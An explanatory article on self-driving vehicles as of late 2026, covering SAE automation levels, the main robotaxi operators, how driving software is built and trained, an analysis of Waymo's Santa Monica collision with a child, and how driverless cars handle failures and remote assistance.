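# Self-driving vehicles: how they operate without a driver, what they are built to achieve, and how their safety is judged

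## What counts as a self-driving vehicle?

A self-driving vehicle is a car, truck or bus that can drive itself, on at least some roads, with no person supervising it. Engineers call the equipment that does this an automated driving system (ADS). It consists of sensors (cameras, radar, and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser light), onboard computers, and software that turns the sensors' data into steering and braking. As of late 2026, several thousand such vehicles carry passengers in American and Chinese cities with nobody at the controls. Most are robotaxis, which people hail by phone.

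In everyday usage, "self-driving" is a loose term. Tesla sells private owners a feature named Full Self-Driving, but they must watch the road the whole time it is on. Because "self-driving" has no agreed standard definition, regulators and companies mostly use terms from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE first published its scale of driving automation in 2014 and reworded it in September 2026.

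### The driving task, and who does it

The scale is based on the driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) explicitly excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel, so a passenger who types in a destination is not driving.

SAE separates the driving task from the fallback, which is the response when part of the system fails or the car reaches the limits of the conditions its makers designed it for. A person or the system must then either keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state for a vehicle that cannot continue its trip. A car stopped on the shoulder qualifies, and one stopped in its own lane can too. The separation matters because a system may be able to drive but unable to handle its own failure.

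The automation levels that matter here differ in who watches the road while the system is on and who must act when something goes wrong.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when something fails | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The person | The person, at any moment | Wherever the maker allows |
| 3 | The system | The person, after an alert or an obvious malfunction | Set conditions |
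| 4 | The system | The system | Set conditions |
| 5 | The system | The system | Anywhere a person could drive |

(At Level 0 the person does everything, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed but not both.)

Most of the driving automation that car buyers can get today is Level 2, including Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Some of these systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but all of them require drivers to keep paying attention.

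Level 3 is awkward because the driver may look away but must take over when alerted. Mercedes-Benz sold a Level 3 feature for highway traffic jams at up to 40 miles per hour, then dropped it in January 2026 in favour of a new Level 2 feature.

At Level 4, the user has no duties while the ADS is driving. According to Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide to the roles at each level, the user need not drive, take over, or decide whether the car should stop. The ADS must reach a minimal risk condition by itself after a serious failure, or when a user ignores a request to take over or asks it to stop driving in this way. Level 5 would also remove the limit to set conditions, but nobody has built a Level 5 vehicle.

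A level applies to the driving feature in use, not to the car, so one vehicle can be at Level 4 on one road and Level 2 on the next. The feature's design determines the roles of the human and the system, whatever people actually do, so someone who is asleep while using a Level 2 feature is still the driver in SAE's terms. The levels describe how driving is divided between the two, not how well or safely the system performs it, so a bad system can still be Level 4. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) includes a note that it is not a safety standard.

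### One trip in two cars

Suppose someone travels about six miles across San Francisco by car in the evening. On the way, a road crew has closed a lane and a worker is waving traffic around it. A few minutes later, one of the car's cameras fails.

In a Level 2 car, the traveller sits in the driver's seat and switches the feature on after pulling out. It steers, keeps its distance from other vehicles and perhaps makes the turns. At the roadworks, it may follow the worker's signals or head for the cones. The driver must already have noticed the worker, because the car may give no warning. When the camera fails, the feature may switch off, and the driver has to take over. Even though the software does most of the steering, the driver is responsible throughout the trip for watching the road and stepping in when something goes wrong.

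In a Level 4 robotaxi the same traveller sits in the back. The company that runs the car is responsible for sending it out in working order. At the roadworks the ADS has to make sense of the worker's gestures. It may put a question to remote assistance, meaning staff at a distance who can answer or suggest a path, but the car keeps control of the steering and brakes throughout. When the camera fails, the ADS has to establish whether the remaining sensors are good enough to go on, and if they are not, it has to find somewhere to stop. The passenger can sleep through all of it without making the trip any more dangerous. (Who pays for a crash is a separate matter, which depends on local law.)

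### Driverless, but only inside the operating domain

The "set conditions" in the table are the system's operating domain: the roads, places, speeds, weather and times in which its makers designed it to drive. A Level 4 vehicle is driverless only within that domain. If thick fog rolls in and the design does not cover it, the car is outside its domain even if it has not moved, and the ADS must respond as it would to a failure.

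In California the domain is also a legal boundary, because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles must approve the domain in which a company deploys. On November 21, 2025, the department approved a much larger area in Northern California for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In November 2026 it reduced Waymo's domain by barring the company from the state's freeways after several cars drove into a closed construction zone, though service on surface streets continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. A Waymo car with an empty front seat may therefore drive itself on a street beside Route 101 but not on Route 101, even though the car and its software are the same.

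The area where a company offers rides can be smaller than the domain, since it also depends on demand and the number of cars. Riders mostly encounter the limits as a service area and operating hours. In Las Vegas, the robotaxis of Zoox, an Amazon company, serve the Strip, the airport, downtown and the Arts District. KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis expand into downtown Las Vegas and the Arts District* gives their hours as 6 a.m. to 3 a.m.

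### From Google's project to a commercial service

Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, drawing on engineers from the Grand Challenges, a series of driverless races that the US Defense Department's research agency had held over the previous five years. For most of the next decade, its cars drove with a trained employee behind the wheel, ready to take over. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. Rivals tested their cars in the same way. In 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, the first pedestrian death on record involving a self-driving car. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service to the general public in part of the Phoenix area with no employee in the car, which is usually considered the start of driverless taxis.

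Robotaxi services grew slowly at first, and the number of competitors fell. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise lost its California permits in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Waymo added San Francisco and Los Angeles, and in 2025 it began carrying riders on freeways in both areas and in Phoenix, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025). Its ride volume more than tripled that year, to 15 million. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. By the end of October it was in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

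### Who carries passengers without a driver in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. It adds its own sensors and computers to ordinary production cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that its whole driverless fleet came to 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, a figure that became public because the company had to recall all of them. Waymo operates in fifteen cities, but its business is still mostly in three. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's September count of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with a few dozen in Denver or San Antonio.

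Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If Bloomberg's fleet numbers are about right, that is twenty-odd rides per car per day. *Fortune* put the national total at more than half a million rides a week by mid-November. Ride counts understate how much the cars are on the road, because nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger, Hubbard found. Waymo is also still expanding its service areas, which grew by nearly 250 square miles across five of its markets in about a week of October, according to Lambert (2026) in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

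Zoox instead built its vehicle from scratch, with no steering wheel or pedals and seats that face each other. The company has served the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas since 2025 and has carried more than a million riders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026). In Santa Monica, where it started in November, only employees and their friends and families can ride so far. It began charging fares in Las Vegas in August 2026, days after federal regulators allowed it to commercially operate a vehicle without human controls, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026). Since November 16, Uber has also sent Zoox vehicles to some of its customers there.

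Tesla is harder to classify because it started its service with employees in the cars and gradually removed them. The service opened in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in each Model Y. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that all 170 Austin rides with tracking data in August 2026, in 54 different vehicles, ran without a monitor. These rides are only a sample, but they show a clear change. According to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026), Tesla announced on September 3 that its robotaxis had passed one million miles without anyone supervising from inside the car, up from 380,000 in late July. Waymo puts its own total at more than 200 million.

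Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals. Texas had 45 of them registered when it launched, and the launch drew a federal audit within a day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. Whether a Tesla robotaxi has a person in charge of it depends on the city. Public Cybercab rides reached Dallas on November 19, where Model Y robotaxis had been running unsupervised since April, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). In Detroit, where Tesla is only testing, about two dozen Cybercabs have human test drivers and temporary steering wheels, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads*.

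China has the only other services on this scale. The largest is Apollo Go, run by the search company Baidu, which reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Waymo was probably ahead by then, since its 15 million rides in 2025 average about 288,000 a week and its ridership grew steeply during the year. Baidu's figure is now a year old, so it is of little use for comparing the two today. Pony.ai and WeRide run smaller driverless fleets in Beijing, Guangzhou and other large cities, and WeRide also operates in Abu Dhabi. All three Chinese companies have tended to enter a new city with safety staff on board and remove them later, as Tesla did in Texas.

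Driverless trucks are at a much earlier stage. Kodiak began commercial runs with empty cabs in December 2024, on private roads in the West Texas oil fields, where there is little other traffic. Aurora followed on public highways in Texas in 2025. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which makes the trucks, but the observer was not there to drive. Aurora's trucks have since become able to go from Fort Worth to Phoenix without a break, about 1,000 miles in 15 hours, which is longer than US rules let a human trucker drive in one shift. Aurora had five driverless trucks at that point.

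## How does the software turn sensor data into driving?

An ADS drives by repeating one cycle many times a second. It measures its surroundings, works out where the car is and what is around it, predicts what other road users will do next, chooses a path, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. Developers broadly agree on those steps. They disagree about which sensors a car needs, whether it should carry a detailed map, and whether to build the steps separately or train a single neural network to do all of them. (Engineers do not write a neural network line by line. They adjust millions or billions of numbers inside it until it gives good outputs on examples.)

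### One cycle, step by step

A car passing a queue of stopped cars outside a school at 17 mph travels about 76 centimetres every tenth of a second, so a delay anywhere in the cycle means it travels further before it responds.

The cycle begins with the sensors. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which the software needs to read signs and to tell a red light from a green one. A single camera image does not measure distance directly, so the software has to infer it, and glare or darkness can hide objects. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has hit something 30 metres away, and many pulses together map the scene in three dimensions, by day or night. Lidar cannot show the colour of a traffic light, and fog, dust and heavy rain scatter its beams. Radar uses radio waves, which get through all three, and measures an object's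 speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency, but its picture is coarse. None of these sensors can reliably detect a person hidden behind a large object, such as a child standing behind a tall SUV.

Next, the car must work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be several metres out between tall buildings, enough to place the car in the wrong lane on a map. Many developers therefore store a high-definition map, which records lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights in detail. The software matches the sensor data against this map to find the car's position much more precisely. Without such a map, the software has to work out the lanes from current sensor data.

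The software then turns pixels and laser points into objects, each with a type, size, position, direction and speed. It follows each object from one cycle to the next, so it can keep track of a cyclist who passes behind a van. For each object, it predicts several possible futures and how likely they are. For example, the car at the head of the queue will probably go straight on, but it might turn. A system can also allow for people it has not detected, by treating the gap between two stopped cars as a place where someone may step out. It is hard to decide how much to slow down for a person who may not be there, and this is the main point in dispute about a collision in Santa Monica in January 2026.

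The planner compares possible paths and speeds for the next few seconds and scores them on collision risk, legality, comfort and progress towards the destination. The control software converts the best plan into a steering angle and an amount of braking or power, and corrects for slopes and wet roads. The car follows only the first fraction of a second of the plan before new sensor data produces another.

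### Modules, one network, or both

For a long time most developers wrote a separate program for each step. In this modular design, each program passes the next one a summary, such as a list of objects. This makes faults easier to find. If the car brakes for nothing, engineers can check the list and see that the recognition program reported a pedestrian who was not there. But a summary leaves things out. "Pedestrian, 1.3 metres tall, standing still" omits the ball rolling into the road in front of her, and improving the planning program cannot recover that information. The number of programs also grows. Waymo once had one for detecting pedestrians and another for noticing when a light turned green, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* calls the result "modular spaghetti" that became unmaintainable at scale.

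An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that turns sensor data into a driving path. When the network produces a bad path in training, an algorithm works backwards through it to calculate how much each internal number contributed to the error (the gradient). The algorithm then adjusts all of these numbers slightly, including those that first process the camera images. The network can therefore learn to respond to the rolling ball if that improves its driving, even though no engineer listed balls as objects to detect.

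Tesla is the best-known company to take this approach. Its Cybercab has eight cameras and neither lidar nor radar, according to Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reported that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told a conference that the company used to prefer modules because they were much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". In a fuller post on October 25, 2025, reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he wrote that values are easier to learn from data than to write down, and that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are ill-defined. Training one network removes those boundaries, because the gradients run from the controls back to the sensor inputs.

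Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports Elluswamy's example of a large puddle that a driver may have to avoid by entering the oncoming lane for a moment. This is reasonable on an empty road but not when a truck is coming, so neither a rule forbidding it nor a rule allowing it always works, and a list of exceptions never seems to end. Human drivers make this trade-off constantly, and recordings of their driving contain examples of it.

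Waymo's design combines the two approaches. The company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a large model with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part, a sensor-fusion encoder, merges camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that can carry detail that no label covers. The slow part, a large vision-language model (VLM) trained on images and text, can interpret unusual scenes. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then tuned it on driving data.

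Waymo's example of why it wants both is a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be clear, in which case nothing about the geometry rules out driving past. The VLM can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another street. It does not steer, because models of this kind are too slow for real-time control and poor at judging space, as Waymo acknowledges. (Whether such a model gives a car anything like general understanding is a further question.)

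Both parts feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do, draws a map and proposes paths for the car. Separate software in the car then checks every proposed path and is meant to block any that would exceed physical limits, break traffic law or risk a collision.

Waymo trains the large model end to end, as Tesla does, which supports Understanding AI's view that the two companies' approaches are similar. Waymo adds the checking layer and an explicit list of objects and lanes that engineers can inspect.

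The checking layer is less useful when it shares mistakes with the model it checks. If the sensors have picked up a wall and the decoder proposes a path through it, the layer can reject the path. If the encoder missed the wall and the layer relies on the encoder's list of objects, the layer will let the path through. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also lists signals for checking paths among the decoder's outputs, and the layer contains learned components, so some errors will probably get through both. The layer should still catch strange paths in scenes that the rest of the system has interpreted correctly, a check that a pure end-to-end model lacks.

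### The disputes over lidar, maps and end-to-end learning

Waymo defends using extra sensors because, it says, no software can make up for missing data. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that when the company trained its models without one or more sensor types, visibility was far worse than with cameras, lidar and radar together. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much." Different sensors also fail in different conditions, so one can compensate for another.

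The argument for using only cameras is that people drive by sight, so cameras already record enough information. On this view, the hard part is interpreting the images, which more data and better models will improve. Cost is another argument for cameras alone. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, lists expensive sensors such as lidar among the obstacles to building self-driving cars in large numbers.

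Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis have shown that a car can drive passengers around a city without lidar, but not yet that it can do so as safely. Human drivers in the United States have a police-reported collision about once every half a million miles, according to an estimate that Waymo's researchers cite. An average driver would therefore have about two collisions in the one million miles Tesla announced in September. A system twice as safe, or half as safe, could easily have the same record by luck.

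Waymo argues that a stored map works like a memory. It helps when visibility is poor and leaves the onboard computer free to deal with what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. But someone has to make the map before service can begin and then keep it correct. Wayve, a British company, trains a single network for the whole driving task. It has put its system into hundreds of cities without high-definition maps and can adapt it to a new place in weeks, according to *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a summary by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital of an interview with Wayve's chief executive. This is good evidence that the approach generalises, but weaker evidence about driverless service, where nobody in the car will correct a misread lane.

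Waymo treats the map as another input alongside the sensors and says AI now updates it. Its expansion to 15 cities suggests that mapping makes growth more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

The dispute over end-to-end learning is harder for outsiders to settle. Thirumalai said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. He argued that even the largest AI models produce false outputs, and that a car cannot undo a mistake and try again. Supporters of end-to-end learning argue that hand-built structure limits what a network can learn, and that relying on data and scale has succeeded in other areas of AI. Both sides are describing their own products. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with 15 years of testing. Waymo did not publish the results of its own trials with the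 article, and Tesla defends its design mainly by arguing that it will scale.

### How the software learns to drive

Training usually begins with imitation. Engineers give the network a recorded moment of driving and adjust it until its path is close to the one the human driver took. Any recorded trip can supply examples, so they are plentiful. However, recordings of careful drivers contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Someone who always keeps to the middle of the lane never shows how to return from the edge. If the network lets the car drift half a metre, the car is in a position that the training hardly covers, and another error is more likely.

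A made-up example shows how badly this can add up. Suppose a network makes 10 decisions a second, or 600 a minute, and gets one in 10,000 wrong when the situation is familiar. If it recovers at once from every error, the expected number of errors in a minute is 600 × 0.0001, or 0.06. In the worst case, one error leaves the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong. The chance of a first error is still about 6%, but on average it comes halfway through the minute and spoils the remaining 300 decisions, so the expected number of errors is about 18. For an error rate ε and T decisions, the expected number is εT with immediate recovery and roughly εT²/2 in the worst case. Real systems fall somewhere between the two, and the gap between them widens on longer drives.

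Replaying recorded data does not solve the problem, because recorded road users don't react to what the new software does. Suppose a test car slowed gently when a driver cut in front of it on a freeway. If the new software brakes hard in the replay, the van behind keeps its recorded speed and hits the car, although a real van driver would probably have braked too. Replay can also make software look better than it is. If the new software pushes in front of a merging car, the recorded driver continues as before, whereas a real one might have swerved into someone else. The camera images are also wrong once the car leaves its original path, because they were recorded from that path.

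For these reasons, developers use closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to what the car does. The simulator also has to generate what the sensors would pick up from the car's new position. Waymo says that methods that reconstruct a scene from recordings produce visual errors when the simulated route strays too far from the original. Its newer simulator generates the scene instead. Waymo built the simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive 3D environments, and adapted the model to produce lidar data as well as camera images.

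Engineers can use this simulator to rerun a real trip in which the car yielded and see whether it could have gone ahead safely. They can also move the other vehicles, change the weather with a typed instruction, or add things the fleet has rarely encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. The rarer the scene, the less real data there is to check the simulation against.

In the simulator, the software learns by reinforcement, trying actions and receiving rewards or penalties for the results. Choosing the reward function, the formula that sets these rewards and penalties, is a problem in itself. The software also gets practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which imitation does not provide.

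Waymo also has an automated critic, a model that looks for poor driving in simulation and in the millions of miles the fleet drives each week. This includes traffic violations, risky moves, jerky turns and uncomfortable braking. When the critic flags an event on the road, Waymo generates better ways of handling the situation, trains the driving software on them, and tests the retrained software in the simulator, where the critic checks whether the fix worked. The new version goes out to the cars only after a separate safety review.

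The models that do best at these jobs are too large to run in a car. Waymo therefore uses distillation, in which it trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a much smaller "student" to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student performs better than it would if trained on the raw data alone, because the teacher's outputs contain more guidance than a recording of what one driver did. Waymo also distils the simulator and the critic because it needs to run them over hundreds of millions of miles. The students in the car have the same layout as the large model, with the checking layer added.

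Waymo builds its driving software, simulator and critic from the same underlying model and presents this as an advantage, since improving the model improves all three. But if the model represents a hazard badly, the driving software may mishandle it, the simulator may never produce it, and the critic may not flag it. Actual driving is the best protection against this, which is a good reason to accept Waymo's claim that nothing replaces miles driven without a human at the wheel. The company once relied heavily on recordings of human driving, but it now has far more recordings from its own driverless cars.

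Waymo calls gradual improvement of a Level 2 driver-assistance system a "false summit" on the way to driverless operation. Tesla took more or less that route, and its robotaxis now run without supervision in several Texas cities, so Waymo's claim looks wrong if it means that this route cannot lead to driverless operation.

### Checking the numbers in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica turned onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped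 Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

Five days after the collision, Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) stated that the car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model". The difference matters to the person hit because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed, and is more than five times as great at 14 mph as at 6.

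The speeds are physically plausible. In metres per second, 17 mph is 7.6, 14 mph is 6.3 and 6 mph is 2.7. A car that brakes steadily from speed v₁ to speed v₂ at a deceleration a travels (v₁² − v₂²) / 2a. A reasonable value of a for hard braking on a dry road is 8.3 metres per second squared, which is the limit for the simulated human driver in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), a study by Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. At that rate, slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.0 metres and 0.6 seconds, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.1 metres and less than 0.2 seconds.

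If both drivers braked equally hard, the robotaxi began braking 1.9 metres earlier than the simulated human would have. At 17 mph a car covers that distance in about a quarter of a second, so the claimed advantage comes entirely from reacting that much sooner. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, but this adds about a metre to both stopping distances and leaves the gap unchanged.

Waymo does not seem to have chosen a slow human driver for the comparison. People often assume that drivers take 1.5 seconds to react, and a car at 17 mph travels 11.4 metres in that time. If the robotaxi began braking half a second after the girl came into view, she was about 7 metres away when she appeared, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds would have hit her at the full 17 mph. To have slowed to 14 mph, the simulated human must have reacted in about three-quarters of a second.

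A more serious objection concerns what happened before she appeared. The comparison rests on Waymo's own model of a human driver. Waymo did not name the model in its statement, but Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thought the claim was based on the company's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Scanlon and colleagues used this model as the simulated human in their study, in which they reran 16 dangerous situations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided a collision in 12 of them and the simulated human in 10.

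Scanlon and colleagues make clear that the simulated human is designed to copy the robotaxi's approach, including its speed, and differs only in how it reacts once the danger appears. If Waymo used this model for Santa Monica, its simulated attentive human was also passing the queue at 17 mph. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that a careful and competent driver would have been more cautious to begin with, because it is not unusual for a child to run out between cars at school drop-off time. There were other warning signs. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the investigation by NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

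Based on rounded figures, the robotaxi would have stopped just short of the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17. Its braking cut its speed from 17 mph to 6, which reduced the square of its speed from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car from any speed up to the square root of 253, or 15.9 mph. Driving 2 mph slower would have helped the girl more than the quarter of a second that Waymo pointed to.

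The car was travelling at 17 mph when the collision happened, about 40 feet into a 25 mph zone. It had just left a 15 mph zone, and Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* concluded that it had probably been speeding there. That does not follow, because a car leaving the zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within a few metres under ordinary acceleration. The car's speed log would show whether it had been speeding in the slower zone.

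The checking layer could not have helped much before the girl appeared, because driving past the queue at 17 mph broke no law and the planned path hit nothing the sensors could detect. The prediction and planning steps would have had to slow the car to allow for someone it had not yet detected. It is also unknown whether most attentive human drivers would have passed that queue at 15 mph or less, and Koopman gives no measurements.

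In June, Waymo (2026) introduced a newer model of a human driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. It can also represent how a competent driver anticipates a risk and avoids getting into danger. Applying this model to 24th Street would test Koopman's objection much more directly than the 14 mph figure does.

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). NHTSA has asked the company for the video and for an explanation of how it sets speeds in school zones, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation in November but reported no outcome.

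## What happens when the vehicle cannot continue?

When a Level 2 feature fails, the person in the driver's seat takes over. A robotaxi has no driver, so backup equipment and software in the car must bring it to a stop. People elsewhere must then help it start again or come and retrieve it.

### From a fault to a standstill

The car first has to detect that something is wrong. Its software checks the sensors, computers, brakes and steering for missing or contradictory signals, and checks whether the car's position and the weather are within its operating domain. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons why a car might be unable to continue. Many are failures or sudden changes within the domain, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio connection or black ice. Others arise at the edge of the domain. The rest are events that the designers did not consider, or whose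 severity they underestimated. These are the hardest to detect, because a car that has misread a scene may give no sign of trouble, whereas a dead camera stops sending images.

The planner then chooses a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach the minimal risk condition. The car can slow down and continue to a better place to stop, pull over, or stop in its lane. The choice depends on what still works and where the car is. If one camera fails, the car can probably still change lanes using its other sensors. But if it can no longer detect traffic in the next lane, crossing that lane may be more dangerous than stopping where it is.

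Stopping in a lane is much more dangerous on a freeway because drivers coming up behind need more distance to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 95 metres at 65 mph, compared with about 24 metres at 25 mph.

If a collision is seconds away, braking may not be the best response either. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports 1,880 simulations of an emergency at a T-junction. Steering strategies avoided the collision in 81% of cases and cut the mean impact speed to 9.0 km/h, from 18.9 km/h with braking alone. These results come from simulations of one junction layout, so they may not hold elsewhere.

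The car can make these manoeuvres only if its brakes, steering, power and computing still work after the fault. If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still brake by pressing hard on the pedal. A driverless car needs a backup that software can operate. Waymo's safety reports describe a secondary braking system, a second steering motor with its own controller and power supply, and independent power sources for the critical systems. A second computer runs in the background and can stop the car if the main one fails.

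Duplication helps most when the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of two braking systems fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if 1% of failures disable both systems, because of a shared software error for example, the chance is about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. A third copy of the same design would add little, since the same error could disable it too. Engineers therefore try to keep the wiring, power and software of the two systems separate.

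### Getting out of the stop

A minimal risk condition is the least risky state available at the time, but Kröger and Brettin stress that it may still be unsafe. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often cars end up stranded, how dangerous their positions are, and how reliably someone resolves the situation.

European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave this state only after its own checks, or a person, on board or remote, confirm that the cause has gone. An international standard from 2024 always requires a person to be involved before the vehicle resumes. In Germany, a remote supervisor must suggest another manoeuvre if the stationary car requests one. In Switzerland, if the car cannot move off by itself, only a driver on the spot may move it.

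Kröger and Brettin found little detail on what should happen when the problem that stopped the car remains. For example, a car that has lost its backup power supply can still drive, but a second failure could leave it without brakes. Someone has to decide whether it should drive to a side street or wait for a tow truck. That person may have had nothing to do for an hour and must quickly understand an unfamiliar scene from incomplete data, so mistakes are likely.

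### What remote staff can see and do

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator, asked seven American operators how their remote staff worked. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had also raised concerns, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

The staff typically see the view from the car's cameras and the plan it proposes. They can answer a question, approve the plan or suggest another path. The ADS then checks the suggestion against its own sensor data and carries it out only if it finds a safe way to. In a demonstration cited in Waymo's reply, a car waited before taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. If nobody responds, the vehicle has to reach safety on its own. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), an Aurora truck, for example, would pull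 off the freeway.

In remote driving, by contrast, a person at a distance works the steering, brakes and accelerator. Tesla was the only company to reply that its staff may do this. They can take control only after everything else has failed and the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph, but as of February they had done so only in training.

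The table combines the companies' replies with answers they later gave to Markey's staff. A millisecond (ms) is a thousandth of a second.

| Operator | Where remote staff work | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
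| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No, apart from the 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report on the inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, treats these delays as a serious risk, citing research that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The concern is justified for remote driving, because a car at 25 mph travels 2.8 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the delay applies once to the picture and again to the command. The delay matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because a person takes seconds to read the scene anyway. The wait for a free member of staff matters more, and the companies disclosed little about it.

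The report's stronger objection to the claim that a car will reject bad advice is an NTSB finding that a Waymo relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, which is illegal. A car can check a suggested path for obstacles, but if it requested help because it could not interpret the scene, it has much less information to check the answer against.

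About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences, though the team that deals with collisions and the police is entirely in the United States. The other six companies use only American staff.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff intervene. Waymo said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%. That drop shows improvement on these obstacles relative to other problems, but it doesn't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen.

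### Is the driver just out of sight?

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving software until 2022, has argued that self-driving companies have not really removed the person. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He suspected that people were more involved than the public might expect, though he said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

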